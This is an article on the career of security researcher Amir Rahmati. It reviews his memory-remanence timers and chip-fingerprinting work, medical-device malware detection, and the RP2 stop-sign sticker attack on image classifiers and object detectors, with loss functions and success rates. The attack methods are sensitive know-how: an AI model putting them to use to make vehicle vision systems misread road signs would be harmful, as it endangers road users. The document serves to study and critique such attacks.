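# Amir Rahmati: from embedded-systems security to adversarial machine learning

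## Career, research groups and collaborators

Amir Rahmati is a computer-security researcher and an assistant professor of computer science at Stony Brook University in New York State, where he directs the Ethos Security and Privacy Lab. Outside his field, he is known mostly for an attack that he and eight co-authors published in 2018, in which a few stickers on a real stop sign caused an image classifier (a model that assigns one label to an image) to misclassify it as a different sign. The work was on display at the Science Museum in London by 2021, according to *Amir Rahmati*, a Stony Brook University speaker biography from that year.

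Rahmati came to machine learning fairly late. His first papers were about chips with no battery, and he also worked on malware in hospitals and on smart-home apps before the stop-sign research. A few terms recur in this work. An embedded device is a small computer inside another object, such as a smartcard, a medical pump or a sensor. An RFID tag is a chip, often without a battery, that draws power from a reader's radio signal and answers the reader's queries. Memory remanence means that stored data survives for a time after a memory chip loses power or the system stops refreshing it. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong, such as the stop sign with stickers.

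Remanence, the persistence of data in a chip after it loses power, can harm or help security. A thief who gets the chip soon after it loses power may still be able to read a secret from it, but a designer can use the fading data to estimate how long the chip has been off.

### From Sharif to Michigan

Rahmati earned a bachelor's degree in computer engineering from Sharif University of Technology in Tehran in 2011. By the next summer he was first author of a paper at USENIX Security, one of the main security conferences. The paper listed his affiliation as the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and its last author was Kevin Fu, then an associate professor there. Fu's Security and Privacy Research Lab worked on implantable medical devices and on computational RFIDs, which are RFID tags that can run programs, according to the University of Michigan's *Kevin Fu named a top influencer in health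 information security*.

Rahmati's three publications from 2012 closely fit that lab's research. All concern SRAM, the fast on-chip memory that holds data only while it has power. Two, a poster and the full paper, present TARDIS, a way for a batteryless chip to tell the time from the decay of its memory. The third describes a way to identify individual chips by the voltage at which their memory cells lose data.

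Fu moved to the University of Michigan in January 2013, and Rahmati had a master's degree from Michigan by 2014. The dates suggest that Rahmati followed Fu, his supervisor, and his papers support this. In August 2013 Fu (2013) wrote on his medical-device security blog about a new $10 million research center on health technology, funded by the National Science Foundation and led by Dartmouth College. Michigan's part was to develop methods for studying how much malware there is in hospital networks. Rahmati's publication list has three titles on medical malware from 2013 and 2014. *WattsUpDoc* is about detecting malware on a medical device from the power the device draws, and two shorter pieces are about how common malware is in clinics and how to study it there. So he was still working on Fu's problems after Fu had changed universities. The exact month of Rahmati's move and his reasons for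 it remain unclear. Fu is now a professor at Northeastern University.

### A hardware dissertation in a smart-home group

Rahmati finished his doctorate at Michigan in 2017 under Atul Prakash, not Fu. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Amir Rahmati* lists Prakash as his only adviser, and Prakash's CV lists Rahmati among the doctoral graduates of 2017. Prakash has been on the Michigan faculty since 1989. Many of his early papers there were about software that lets several people work on one document at once. By the mid-1990s he was also publishing on security, at first on access control and programs downloaded over a network, and later on leaks of information through web traffic and on Android phones. By 2016 he was studying smart homes, where apps from outside developers control locks, lights and sensors.

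Rahmati's dissertation, *Attacking and Defending Emerging Computer Systems Using The Memory Remanence Effect* (2017), is an odd fit for that group. Judging by its title, it is about hardware memory, but none of the twenty entries on Prakash's CV that list Rahmati as a co-author is about memory chips. The earliest of these entries dates from August 2016, and some are the preprint and final version of the same paper. Rahmati's own list has eight titles on memory chips or memory-based clocks between 2012 and 2016, and none after that.

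The dissertation therefore probably collects research that Rahmati began with Fu and continued alongside his papers with Prakash, which were about something else. The two verbs in its title fit work he had already published. TARDIS uses remanence for defence. *Probable Cause*, from 2015, describes an attack. Some memory saves power by tolerating errors in what it stores, and those errors can reveal which machine the data came from. This account of the dissertation is inferred from titles and dates, because the catalogue records give its title, university, year and adviser but not its committee or chapters.

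The smart-home work was about how much power an app should have. FlowFence (2016) confines code that handles sensitive data to what Prakash calls quarantined modules, which run on a hub in the home or on a server. ContexIoT (2017) patches apps automatically so that a permission can depend on the context in which the app uses it. Tyche sorts permissions by risk, so that users can let an app do something harmless without also letting it do something dangerous. It won the best-paper award at IEEE's secure-development conference in 2018. The team also worked on trigger-action platforms such as IFTTT, where people set rules of the form "if this happens, do that". Such a platform must hold OAuth tokens, which let it act on a user's other accounts and devices, and anyone who stole the tokens would have the same access. A 2018 paper on what the team called decentralized action integrity proposed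 ways to make those tokens less dangerous.

Two of Prakash's other students co-wrote many of these papers. Earlence Fernandes, who also graduated in 2017 and now teaches at the University of California, San Diego, is a co-author on seventeen of the twenty joint entries. Kevin Eykholt, now at IBM Research, is on twelve. In the summer of 2017, Fernandes, Eykholt, Prakash and Rahmati released the first version of the stop-sign paper with researchers at the University of Washington and the University of California, Berkeley.

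Prakash presents the move from door locks to neural networks as part of the same research. His web page lists the attack under "IoT Security Research", in the same sentence as ContexIoT and the work on OAuth tokens. In that view, a car's camera is another sensor through which an outsider can influence a machine. After the attack, the ride-hailing company Didi gave Prakash $150,000 in 2018 to make machine learning more robust, and Ford gave $220,000 in 2019 for work on autonomous vehicles whose sensors are under attack.

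### Samsung and the Ethos lab

The published 2018 version of the stop-sign paper lists Samsung Research America as an affiliation for Rahmati. He was probably there only briefly, since he completed his doctorate in 2017 and joined Stony Brook as an assistant professor in 2018. His role at Samsung is unclear, and a 2021 biography from Stony Brook University mentions his Michigan doctorate and Stony Brook post but not Samsung. The affiliation does not make the attack a Samsung project, because the first version of the paper came out in the year he graduated.

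At Stony Brook he leads the Ethos Lab, whose stated aim is to improve the security of emerging technologies, including the internet of things, machine learning and augmented reality (software that lays digital images over the user's view of the world). The lab's description of its work reflects his earlier research on batteryless chips. The lab expects that many devices with little energy and computing power will have access to people's data, and it describes its research as a way to build security into such devices.

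In practice the lab's research is broader. Since 2018 Rahmati has published on Android phones, cloud platforms, logging in with signals from the body, and using language models to disguise scripts. He has also returned to medical devices, which he first worked on with Fu. A 2023 paper covers attacks that feed false signals to implantable defibrillators, and a 2024 paper covers artificial pancreas systems, which dose insulin automatically.

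Sanket Goutam, one of Rahmati's doctoral students, wrote a master's thesis at North Carolina State University on controlling network access in smart homes and spent a couple of years as an engineer at HPE Aruba Networks before joining Ethos. At Ethos, he and Yoonsang Kim shared first authorship of Erebus (2023), an access-control system for augmented reality, with Rahmati and Arie Kaufman as co-authors. Since the summer of 2023, Goutam has also worked part-time at Samsung Research America, Rahmati's former employer, on Samsung's Knox security products for businesses.

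Rahmati kept working with members of his old Michigan group after he left. He and Prakash have three joint entries from 2019 and 2020, all on making classifiers harder to fool. Eykholt and Pratik Vaishnavi are co-authors on all three, and Vaishnavi is first author of two. Some of these collaborators had also built the attack.

Much of Rahmati's outside funding on record is military. The State University of New York (SUNY), which includes Stony Brook, lists five grants for him, including two from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research and two from the Office of Naval Research. He was a co-investigator on all five, and all have ended.

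Stanley Bak was the lead investigator on the two Air Force grants, which ran from December 2021 to January 2024. Bak works on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system behaves as it should. The project covered reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward, and verifying that such a program still works when its sensors are noisy. Bak and Rahmati have kept publishing together on control systems.

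The Navy's money came through two large projects on energy resilience, with thirteen and eighteen investigators, and the grant records don't show how much of it went to Rahmati or for what. The remaining grant, with Erez Zadok and Scott Smolka, was for cross-checking implementations of TLS 1.3, a protocol that encrypts web traffic.

His other regular collaborator at Stony Brook is Nick Nikiforakis, a web-security researcher. Together they have measured bot activity and fraud on the live web, in studies of automated browsing (2021), unwanted vulnerability scanning (2023), scams in comments on media platforms (2024) and cryptocurrency investment scams (2025).

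### Honours, rank and public statements

Rahmati's most recent honours are for inventing. On February 20, 2025, the National Academy of Inventors named him in a class of 162 senior members. Stony Brook University's *Stony Brook's Amir Rahmati Named Senior Member of National Academy of Inventors* (2025) describes the grade as being for academics with a record of patents, licensing and commercialisation. In June 2026, the academy's Stony Brook chapter gave him one of its three Young Academic Inventor Awards, which go to early-career faculty and carry a $1,000 prize. Neither announcement names a patent or product of his, so it is hard to know which part of his research earned the recognition. He is also a senior member of the engineering society IEEE.

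Pallas (2026) lists Rahmati as an assistant professor in *Stony Brook Celebrates Inventors Turning Research into Real-World Impact*, a report on the June ceremony. Rahmati's undated Stony Brook University faculty page, *Amir Rahmati*, gives the same rank.

When the academy elected him, Rahmati told Stony Brook University that he was honoured to join inventors who want to turn research into "technologies that make a difference in people's lives". The clearest signs of a general position on security are in two pieces he co-wrote. In 2017 he, Fernandes, Eykholt and Prakash wrote an article in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* on whether research into the internet of things was a rehash of old ideas or posed new intellectual challenges. *The State of Physical Attacks on Deep Learning Systems* followed a year later at HotSec, a summit on new security topics. Judging by its title, it is an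 overview of attacks like the one on the stop sign.

None of the 56 titles on Rahmati's publication list concerns AI governance or dangers from AI beyond the security of particular systems. The closest to policy writing are two contributions to a *Cyber Conflict Report* in 2013, neither with AI in its title, one on state repression and the other on when an insider is justified in leaking.

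## Bench measurements of memory and power

A contactless card has power only for the few hundred milliseconds that a reader supplies it. The card can run a clock during that time, but the clock stops when the card leaves the reader's field. When the card powers up again, it has no record of whether five seconds or five days have passed. An attacker who wants the card's secret key can therefore send queries as fast as the radio link allows.

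*TARDIS* (Rahmati, Salajegheh and colleagues, 2012), which Rahmati led in Fu's group, lists attacks that depend on this weakness. One group extracted the key of the MIFARE DESFire, a smartcard used for transit payments, in seven hours, with 250,000 queries at about ten per second. An attack on a chip used in car immobilisers needed about 75,000 queries. Finding the password that permanently disables a retail RFID tag took 200 queries.

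A pause between answers would slow all of these attacks, but timing a pause requires a clock. A clock chip needs a battery, and asking the reader for the time means trusting the attacker who operates it. Some card makers use counters instead. A French passport from 2010 answers more slowly after each failed attempt, up to a delay of 14 seconds. It keeps that delay until someone reads it correctly, even if it has spent days out of range.

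TARDIS, short for "Time and Remanence Decay in SRAM", uses the decay of data in the chip's memory instead. At power-up, the software sets a block of SRAM cells to 1 and stores the chip's temperature. When the power goes out, the cells start to decay to 0. At the next power-up, the software counts the zeros and measures the temperature again. If the temperature has changed in an unexpected way, it returns an error. Otherwise, it looks up the elapsed time in a table that the designers made from tests at different temperatures.

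The number of memory cells that read 0 levels off at about half, because small manufacturing differences make each cell tend to start up as either 0 or 1. A cell that tends towards 1 reads 1 however long the power was off. The timer has run out when about half the cells read 0.

As a demonstration, the team stored a small picture of the time machine from *Doctor Who* in a chip's memory and cut the power for 150, 190 and 210 seconds. Longer cuts distorted the picture more.

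### Why the ones last

The ones survive for a while because the supply voltage doesn't drop to zero at once. A capacitor across the chip's power supply stores charge and drains slowly. The voltage falls at a rate of *I/C*, where *I* is the current the chip draws and *C* is the capacitance. Above 1.4 volts the test chip runs and draws at least 250 microamps. Below that it shuts down, and the current falls by a factor of roughly 30 to 1,000. With a 10-microfarad (µF) capacitor, these figures imply that the supply reaches 1.4 volts in under a tenth of a second and half a volt within another 18 seconds. Nearly all of the measurable time passes below half a volt.

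Each cell has a data retention voltage, the lowest supply voltage at which it can hold a bit. On the test chip, the first cells failed at about 150 millivolts and the last at about 50. The number of zeros therefore depends almost entirely on the lowest voltage the supply reaches during the power cut, and measurements at several temperatures confirmed this. Temperature, capacitor size and memory size matter mainly because they change how fast the voltage falls.

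The team fitted a simple model to this. Let α be the share of cells that tend towards 0, and suppose their retention voltages follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the supply falls as low as *v*, the expected share of zeros is

$$D(v) = \alpha\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{v-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Far above μ almost no cells have failed, and far below it the share approaches α, about one half.

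The timer therefore has three stages. With a 10 µF capacitor at 26°C, no cells changed in the first 175 seconds or after 225 seconds. The software can estimate a power cut's length only if it falls between those times. Otherwise, it can determine only whether the cut was shorter than 175 seconds or longer than 225. The team lengthened the cuts in 20-second steps, so both boundaries are approximate.

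### The measurements

All the chips belonged to Texas Instruments' MSP430 family of low-power microcontrollers. The team kept each chip in a thermal chamber while a computer-controlled unit cut and restored its power. They ran at least ten trials of each experiment. Capacitor size had by far the largest effect.

| Added capacitor | First cell changes after | Decay is complete after |
|---|---|---|
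| none | 1.22 s | 2.10 s |
| 10 µF | 175 s | 225 s |
| 100 µF | 1,130 s (19 min) | 1,977 s (33 min) |
| 1,000 µF | 11,700 s (3.3 h) | 21,200 s (5.9 h) |
| 10,000 µF | 143,000 s (40 h) | over 196,400 s (55 h) |

The team estimated these times by recording how the voltage fell with each capacitor and using the model to calculate when the cells would fail. It stopped the longest test early. The table also contradicts the paper's introduction, which gives an expiry time of more than two hours for a 100 µF capacitor at room temperature. The table gives about 33 minutes, and reaching two hours would require a considerably larger capacitor. The team says devices of this size carry anything from tens of picofarads to tens of microfarads. A card at the low end of that range would have a timer of about two seconds, much like the first row.

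Without an added capacitor, decay took about 80% less time at 50°C than at 28°C, so the software needs a temperature reading. The sensor on these chips can be wrong by 3°C, which would throw the time estimate off by about 20% if the effect of heat is spread evenly between 28°C and 50°C.

Three chips of the same model gave closely matching curves, so the team concluded that one lookup table could work for every chip of a given model. Memory decayed faster in chips that had more of it, as the team expected, because more cells leak more current. But the three models in that comparison also used different amounts of power, so memory size may not fully explain the difference.

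Running the timer once on 256 bytes of memory uses 48.75 microjoules and takes 15.20 milliseconds. A 10 µF capacitor charged to 4.5 volts, as in that test, holds about 101 microjoules, so one run uses nearly half of its energy. A reader that is still supplying power can replace that energy, but a sensor running on small amounts of harvested energy might not have enough.

The team also put the timer on the Moo, a programmable batteryless tag. On five Moos with 10 µF capacitors, the timer ran out after 12.03 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.11 seconds. The bench chip had taken 225 seconds with the same size of capacitor. The Moo's sensors, other circuitry and different microcontroller, which has 32 times as much memory, probably drain the capacitor faster. The paper gives 145.85 seconds for a similar tag with a "100 mF" capacitor. That must be a misprint for 100 µF, the value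 in the 2016 journal version, because a capacitor 10,000 times larger would last far more than twelve times as long.

### What the delay buys

At ten queries per second, the DESFire attack's 250,000 queries take about seven hours. If the card answered only once every 12.03 seconds, they would take about 35 days. The 12.03 seconds comes from the Moo, and the DESFire card's own capacitor and chip would set a different delay. If the delay were two seconds, as on a chip with no added capacitor, the attack would take about six days.

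The same 12-second delay adds only about 40 minutes to the 200-query attack on retail tags, so throttling works well only against attacks that need many queries.

The team programmed the Moo for three uses. A retail tag could "sleep" after purchase and wake later, so that shops couldn't track the buyer but a smart fridge could still read it. A credit card could sound a buzzer if someone read it twice in quick succession. A passport could delay its answers after failed attempts, then stop delaying once it had been out of range for long enough. The timer lasted 12 seconds, but the team wanted about a minute for the credit card and 14 seconds for the passport, so both would need a larger capacitor than the Moo's.

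Fu made the commercial case for the defence in RFID Journal's *Blunting Brute-Force Attacks*, arguing that most contactless smartcards already have SRAM, so it would need a few lines of code and no new hardware. That holds for cards whose existing capacitor gives a useful delay. On other cards, the lack of extra hardware limits the timer.

### Attacks on the timer

The team considered four ways an attacker could try to distort the timer itself. It responded to them with arguments and did not test the attacks.

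Heating the card makes the memory decay faster. If heat shortened the Moo's timer by the same 80% as on the bench, the 35-day attack would take about a week. Cooling slows the decay, which helps an attacker who wants the card to underestimate the elapsed time. The team counters both with the temperature check. But a card also changes temperature when it goes from a warm pocket to a cold street, so the designer has to decide how much change is suspicious and what the card should do then. If it refuses to answer, an attacker can use a hairdryer to disable it temporarily.

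A pulse attack evades the check by heating the card while it is off and returning it to its original temperature before the next power-up. As a defense, the team proposed a thermal fuse that trips permanently or detectably at high temperature. This is a reasonable fix, but TARDIS would then need extra hardware, and its main selling point is that it needs only software.

In a voltage-control attack, the attacker stops the timer by supplying too little power for the chip to start but enough for the cells to keep their ones. The team thought this would be difficult over the air, because the power reaching a tag varies with distance and surroundings, and a single dip would let cells decay irreversibly. Later work makes the idea more credible for devices an attacker can touch. *SRAM Has No Chill* describes Volt Boot, an attack that preserves on-chip SRAM through a power cycle. According to *The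 Art of SRAM Security*, a Virginia Tech dissertation that includes the same attack, a simple voltage probe on the chip's external power pins is enough. Neither covers radio-powered tags. A stopped timer would help someone trying to outlast a time limit, but not someone guessing a throttled card's key, who needs the time to pass.

The dissertation raises another problem for a timer that relies on a fixed table, which is that transistors age. Its experiments used accelerated ageing to imprint hidden data in SRAM cells. A card that stores ones in the same cells for years might drift from its original calibration. The 2012 experiments didn't cover ageing.

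### Faster and finer versions

In *On the Effectiveness of the Remanence Decay Side-Channel to Clone Memory-based PUFs* (2013), Oren, Sadeghi and Wachsmann proposed a much faster way to read the timer. Their main subject was an attack that uses fading memory to copy a chip's secret identity, but they also measured two custom chips and found that each chip's cells fail in a stable order. Given that order, software can check a group of cells in the middle, then continue with the earlier or later half depending on whether the group has failed. For 256 bytes, this takes about 11 checks instead of reading all 2,048 bits. To find out only whether the timer has expired, the software can check just the cells that fail last.

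The improvement would require a manufacturer to profile every chip and store its order in permanent memory, because the order on one chip was unrelated to the order on the other (the correlation was −0.053). The original version needs only one table per model. Oren and colleagues described the improvement but did not build it.

*Persistent Clocks for Batteryless Sensing Devices* (Hester, Tobias and colleagues, 2016), on which Rahmati is third of eight authors, repeats the SRAM results and introduces CusTARD, which uses added hardware instead. CusTARD charges a separate small capacitor and measures how much voltage is left at the next power-up. Because this capacitor doesn't have to power the whole chip, it drains slowly and predictably. The chip can also read its voltage far more finely than it can count failed cells.

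The team tested CusTARD with a 0.1 µF capacitor on power cuts of up to 40 seconds, in one-second steps, seven times each. The mean error stayed below 10%. The abstract gives 45 seconds as the limit, slightly beyond the tested range. Both figures are for the added capacitor, not SRAM. Charging and reading the capacitor took about 0.32 microjoules, less than a hundredth of the energy TARDIS needs. Hester and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker holding the device could remove the capacitor or change its voltage, though this matters less for a sensor that timestamps its readings than for a bank card.

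### Telling chips apart

TARDIS works because thousands of cells, taken together, behave much the same on every chip of a model. Individual cells vary from chip to chip, and two of Rahmati's other papers use this variation to identify chips.

In *DRV-Fingerprinting* (2012), Holcomb, Rahmati and three colleagues used the data retention voltage of each memory cell as an identifier. Earlier methods recorded only whether a cell starts up as 0 or 1. The new method writes each value to the cell, lowers the supply voltage in steps of about 10 millivolts and records the voltage at which the cell flips, which yields far more information per cell.

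The team then took a fingerprint from 16 cells and searched for its match among 240 fingerprints. The closest match was the right one 99.7% of the time, against 71.7% for start-up values. Much of that gap comes from ties, because the right answer shared first place with others in another 24.7% of the start-up tests. The 240 fingerprints came from only two chips, with 120 blocks of memory on each, so the experiment shows that blocks of cells differ but is little evidence about a population of 240 chips. Two readings of the same cells, one at 27°C and the other at 40°C, could differ as much as readings from different cells. The team suggested longer fingerprints as a remedy. Xu, Rahmati and colleagues later returned to the method in a journal article, *Reliable physical unclonable functions using data retention voltage of SRAM Cells*, with Rahmati again second of five authors.

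*DRV-Fingerprinting* uses identification to recognise genuine chips, whereas *Probable Cause* (2015), by Rahmati as first author with Hicks and two others, treats it as a threat to privacy. The later paper studies error-tolerant, or "approximate", DRAM. DRAM is the main memory of most computers, and it stores bits as charge that must be refreshed many times a second. Refreshing it less often saves energy, but the fastest-leaking cells then lose their bits. These cells differ from chip to chip, so the errors in an anonymously posted picture could carry a fingerprint of its owner's computer.

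To make a fingerprint, the attacker compares several outputs with their correct versions and keeps the errors that appear in all of them. To test a new output, the attacker checks what share of those errors is missing from it. The team tried this on 90 outputs from ten 32-kilobyte chips, at three temperatures and three error rates. The missing share was about a hundred times larger for outputs from the wrong chip than for outputs from the right one, which made them easy to tell apart. In a separate test of one chip, 98% of the bits that failed in one run also failed in the other 20.

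The team described the chips as "two decades past their prime". A test of one newer DDR2 memory chip found the same stable pattern of weak cells, but a larger share of its cells leaked quickly.

The attack is harder for someone who never touches the computer and has only the files its owner publishes. Each file occupies a different part of memory, so the attacker has to join partial fingerprints where they overlap. The team emulated this by running an image-processing program on an ordinary computer, recording which parts of memory the program used and calculating the errors from the team's model. After about 90 samples of 10 megabytes each, the partial fingerprints began to merge into one. An attacker would need more samples for a complete fingerprint. The attack also works only if the attacker can work out where the errors are and the victim's computer uses approximate memory. Scattering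 each file's pages randomly through memory would make the joining much harder, but would add some memory-management overhead.

### Malware and the hospital reports

Strict validation rules make it difficult or costly to install antivirus software on many medical devices. In *WattsUpDoc* (2013), Clark, Ransford and colleagues proposed detecting malware without modifying the device, by measuring the power it draws from the wall outlet, since malware makes a computer do extra work. Rahmati is the third of the paper's seven authors.

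The team repeatedly infected a pharmaceutical compounder, a machine that mixes drugs, in a controlled laboratory. The compounder ran Windows XP Embedded, according to the team's own account, Secure Medicine's *WattsUpDoc* (2013). In the same account, the team invited manufacturers and hospitals to help with field tests. SC Magazine's *Hospitals testing AC monitoring platform to spot malware in medical devices* later reported that the system detected known malware at least 94% of the time.

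Some of the researchers formed a company, Virta Labs, in Ann Arbor to sell the technology. In April 2015 WeLiveSecurity's *WattsUpDoc* (2015), citing The Register, reported that two large US hospitals "are trialling" the system. What appears to be The Register's own article, carried by Zeus News, said only that the hospitals would begin using it "in the next few months". None of the coverage names the hospitals, and it supports only a planned trial, not a deployment.

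The news reports also credit the system to Benjamin Ransford and Denis Foo Kune, who ran the company, though Foo Kune is not an author of the 2013 paper. MPO's *Medical Device Security Is Target of Malware Detection Tool* (2015) names Fu as co-founder and chief scientist but gives Rahmati no role.

### From a few chips to many

Repeating a test ten times on one chip shows how consistent that chip's results are, but measuring how much chips differ requires testing more chips. TARDIS was tested on three chips, while *DRV-Fingerprinting* used two and *Probable Cause* used ten. If three randomly chosen chips all behave as expected, up to 63% of the rest could still behave differently, at the 95% confidence level. With ten chips, the limit is 26%.

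The physical effect is better established than these measurements alone would show, because every SRAM cell loses its bit below some voltage and every DRAM cell leaks charge. Oren and colleagues saw SRAM on another manufacturer's chips lose its data in the same gradual way, but within two milliseconds, because they forced the supply to zero. A card maker could rely on the effect but would have to measure the delay again for each design.

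## Laboratory and road tests of attacks on vision models

A camera on a moving car sees a road sign from a new distance and angle in every frame, so an alteration that fools a model in one photograph may not fool it in the next. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, tried to make an alteration that kept working as the view changed. The final version appeared in 2018 at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference.

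Rahmati had eight co-authors. Eykholt, Prakash and Chaowei Xiao were at Michigan; Fernandes, Ivan Evtimov and Tadayoshi Kohno were at the University of Washington; and Bo Li and Dawn Song were at Berkeley. Rahmati listed both Stony Brook and Samsung as affiliations. The paper marks Eykholt and Evtimov as equal contributors and lists Rahmati fifth. It has no statement of who did what, so his share of the work is unknown.

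### How RP2 computes a sticker

The team called its method Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. It is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker computes the alteration with full knowledge of the target model. The attacker also chooses the wrong answer in advance, such as "Speed Limit 45" for a stop sign. A program then searches for the alteration δ that minimises

$$\lambda\lVert M_x\cdot\delta\rVert_p+\mathrm{NPS}+\mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\,J\big(f_\theta(x_i+T_i(M_x\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\big)$$

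The first term measures the size of the alteration, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises large changes. The mask *M* is a grid of ones and zeros that cancels any change outside chosen areas of the sign. Earlier methods had also altered the background, which an attacker who can repaint a sign cannot control.

NPS is a "non-printability score", which the team borrowed from earlier work on face recognition. For each colour in the alteration, the program multiplies together its distances from all the colours a printer can produce. The product is zero if the colour matches one of them and grows as the colour moves away from them all.

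The last term averages the loss *J* over many pictures *x* of the sign. The loss is small when *f*, the classifier's output for the altered picture, is close to the target label *y\**. Some pictures are photographs taken from different distances and angles and in different light, and others are synthetic variations with new crops or brightness. The function *T* makes the alteration follow the sign, so if the sign is tilted in a picture, the stickers tilt with it. An alteration that works only from straight ahead has a high average loss.

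To decide where the stickers should go, the team ran the search with a mask over the whole sign and a penalty that favours changing few pixels. The resulting changes clustered where the classifier was most vulnerable. The team then put a smaller mask over those areas and ran the search again. It shaped some masks like graffiti, which people are used to seeing on signs. The attacker prints the result, cuts it out and sticks it on the sign.

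### Fifteen positions and a drive

The team tested the attack on two sign classifiers it had built. It trained LISA-CNN, a small network, on 17 common American signs, and LISA-CNN labelled 91% of its test images correctly. It trained GTSRB-CNN on German signs, and that network reached 95.7% accuracy. The team had no German stop signs to put stickers on, so it replaced the German stop signs in the data with American ones.

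For the laboratory test, the team photographed the sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier gave the altered sign the chosen wrong label and had labelled the unaltered sign correctly from the same position. With black and white stickers in an abstract pattern, LISA-CNN classified the sign as "Speed Limit 45" in 100% of the images. Some margins were narrow, such as at 5 feet and 45 degrees, where it assigned a probability of 37% to the speed limit and 31% to the stop sign. GTSRB-CNN gave its target label, "Speed Limit 80", from 12 of the 15 positions (80%) and still labelled the stop sign correctly from two of the others. Stickers spelling "LOVE" and "HATE" were less effective, succeeding against LISA-CNN from ten positions. All five failures were at 10 feet or less.

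For the road test, the team mounted a phone on a car, began filming about 250 feet from the sign and drove towards it at up to 20 miles per hour. They then cropped every tenth frame to the sign and ran it through the classifier. The abstract stickers caused the intended misclassification in 84.8% of these frames for LISA-CNN and 87.5% for GTSRB-CNN. The paper gives no frame counts. At 20 miles per hour the approach takes about nine seconds, so a phone filming 30 frames a second would yield only about 26 sampled frames per drive, or more at lower speeds.

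Eykholt and colleagues reasoned that a self-driving car would probably take a majority vote over several frames, and that either rate was high enough for the attack to win that vote. They didn't have any car's software to check this against, and later tests on commercial cars gave different results.

The team cropped every image by hand. With looser, partly random crops, the attack produced its intended error less often, in 70% of cases for LISA-CNN and 60% for GTSRB-CNN, although the classifiers were still wrong in 90% and 100% of cases. The attacker also needs the model's internal weights. The team thought an attacker could approximate them by reverse engineering, but left open whether attacks could work without that access. The team's use of its own classifiers was a smaller weakness, because RP2 also worked on the widely used Inception-v3 classifier. A single sticker made Inception-v3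 label a microwave as a phone in nine of ten photographs.

### Who was first

Other researchers had shown that adversarial examples work in the physical world before this team did, and the team's paper cites their work. Some accounts of Rahmati's career wrongly credit the team with the first demonstration. Kurakin and colleagues had printed altered images and found that a classifier still got them wrong when it saw the prints through a phone camera. Sharif and colleagues had fooled face-recognition systems with patterns on eyeglass frames. The team describes one of its stop-sign attacks, a poster covering the whole sign, as a version of Kurakin's method.

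The attack was new in using stickers on a real, full-size object and in working across a wide range of distances and angles. Kurakin's group had altered pictures on paper, and Sharif's had worked with faces in fairly stable conditions. Athalye and colleagues were making 3D-printed adversarial objects at about the same time, but computed them from synthetic views alone. The team also proposed the two-stage test, first in the laboratory and then from a car, because no standard method existed.

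UW Tech Policy Lab's *See our work on Adversarial Machine Learning at the Science Museum* (2019) calls the team "one of the first" to fool a machine-learning system by altering real objects, which is about right. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) credits the team more narrowly with being the first to investigate the robustness of traffic-sign classifiers.

### The argument over detectors

A classifier labels a picture of a sign that it is given, but a car must first find the sign. It does this with an object detector, a model that locates and labels the objects in a whole scene. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two common detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the team's own photographs and videos. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

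They blamed the cropping, because once a sign is tightly cropped and resized, it looks much the same from 40 feet away as from 5, except for lost detail. The classifier therefore receives images without most of the variation that RP2 was supposed to withstand. Detectors draw their boxes less accurately, so a pattern can appear anywhere within the box. They can also use the sign's surroundings as evidence. The team's classifiers worked on images of only 32 by 32 pixels, which may have made them easier to fool.

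Lu and colleagues concluded that an attack on a road-sign classifier was "of no particular interest in and of itself", because no application classifies tightly cropped signs. That seems too harsh, since a detector also has to label what it finds. But they were right about the signs they tested, and they were careful not to claim that detectors were immune. The exchange was friendly. The stop-sign team supplied sharper videos and commented on the draft, and Lu and colleagues thanked its members by name, including Rahmati. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (December 2017) repeated that Faster R-CNN reliably detected the original signs.

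Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) replied in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, presented at the security workshop WOOT. Florian Tramèr of Stanford had joined the group, and Rahmati was again fifth of nine authors. The team accepted that the original RP2 was not enough for detectors and changed it in three ways.

The first change was to the loss. YOLO v2 divides an image into 361 cells and proposes five boxes in each, and any one of those 1,805 boxes could reveal the sign. The new loss is therefore the highest stop-sign probability in any box:

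$$J_d(x,y)=\max_{s,\,b}\,P(s,b,y,f_\theta(x))$$

where *s* is the cell, *b* the box and *y* the stop-sign label. Pushing this maximum below the detection threshold makes the sign disappear. The second change was to place and rotate the sign at random during the search, because early versions failed when the sign moved within the image. The third was to penalise sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, since blocky patterns stopped working at a distance.

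The team computed the attack on YOLO v2, filmed the signs from 30 feet and closer, and ran Faster R-CNN on the same videos to test whether the attack also worked on a different model. Each percentage is the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign.

| Detector and setting | Poster over the whole sign | Two stickers |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, laboratory | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLO v2, outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
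| Faster R-CNN, laboratory | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

This result counters the claim that nobody had fooled a detector with a physical sign. It is weaker evidence about stickers on a street, where Faster R-CNN still found the sign in four out of five frames. The paper also gives no miss rate for an unaltered sign filmed in the same way, so some of the outdoor misses may be ordinary errors. The missing comparison matters most for Faster R-CNN, because the version the team used reports an object only when its confidence is at least 80%.

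Another group reached a similar result at about the same time. *ShapeShifter* (2018) describes posters that fool Faster R-CNN, but says a person would probably notice them.

Another objection, made in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), is that covering a stop sign with a bag or knocking it down takes far less expertise than these attacks. The best answer is that stickers might stay up longer, since drivers can still read the sign and may take the stickers for vandalism. Even so, a more robust sign reader would not be enough to make a car safe, because signs also blow over and the car must cope when one is missing.

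### From the museum to commercial cars

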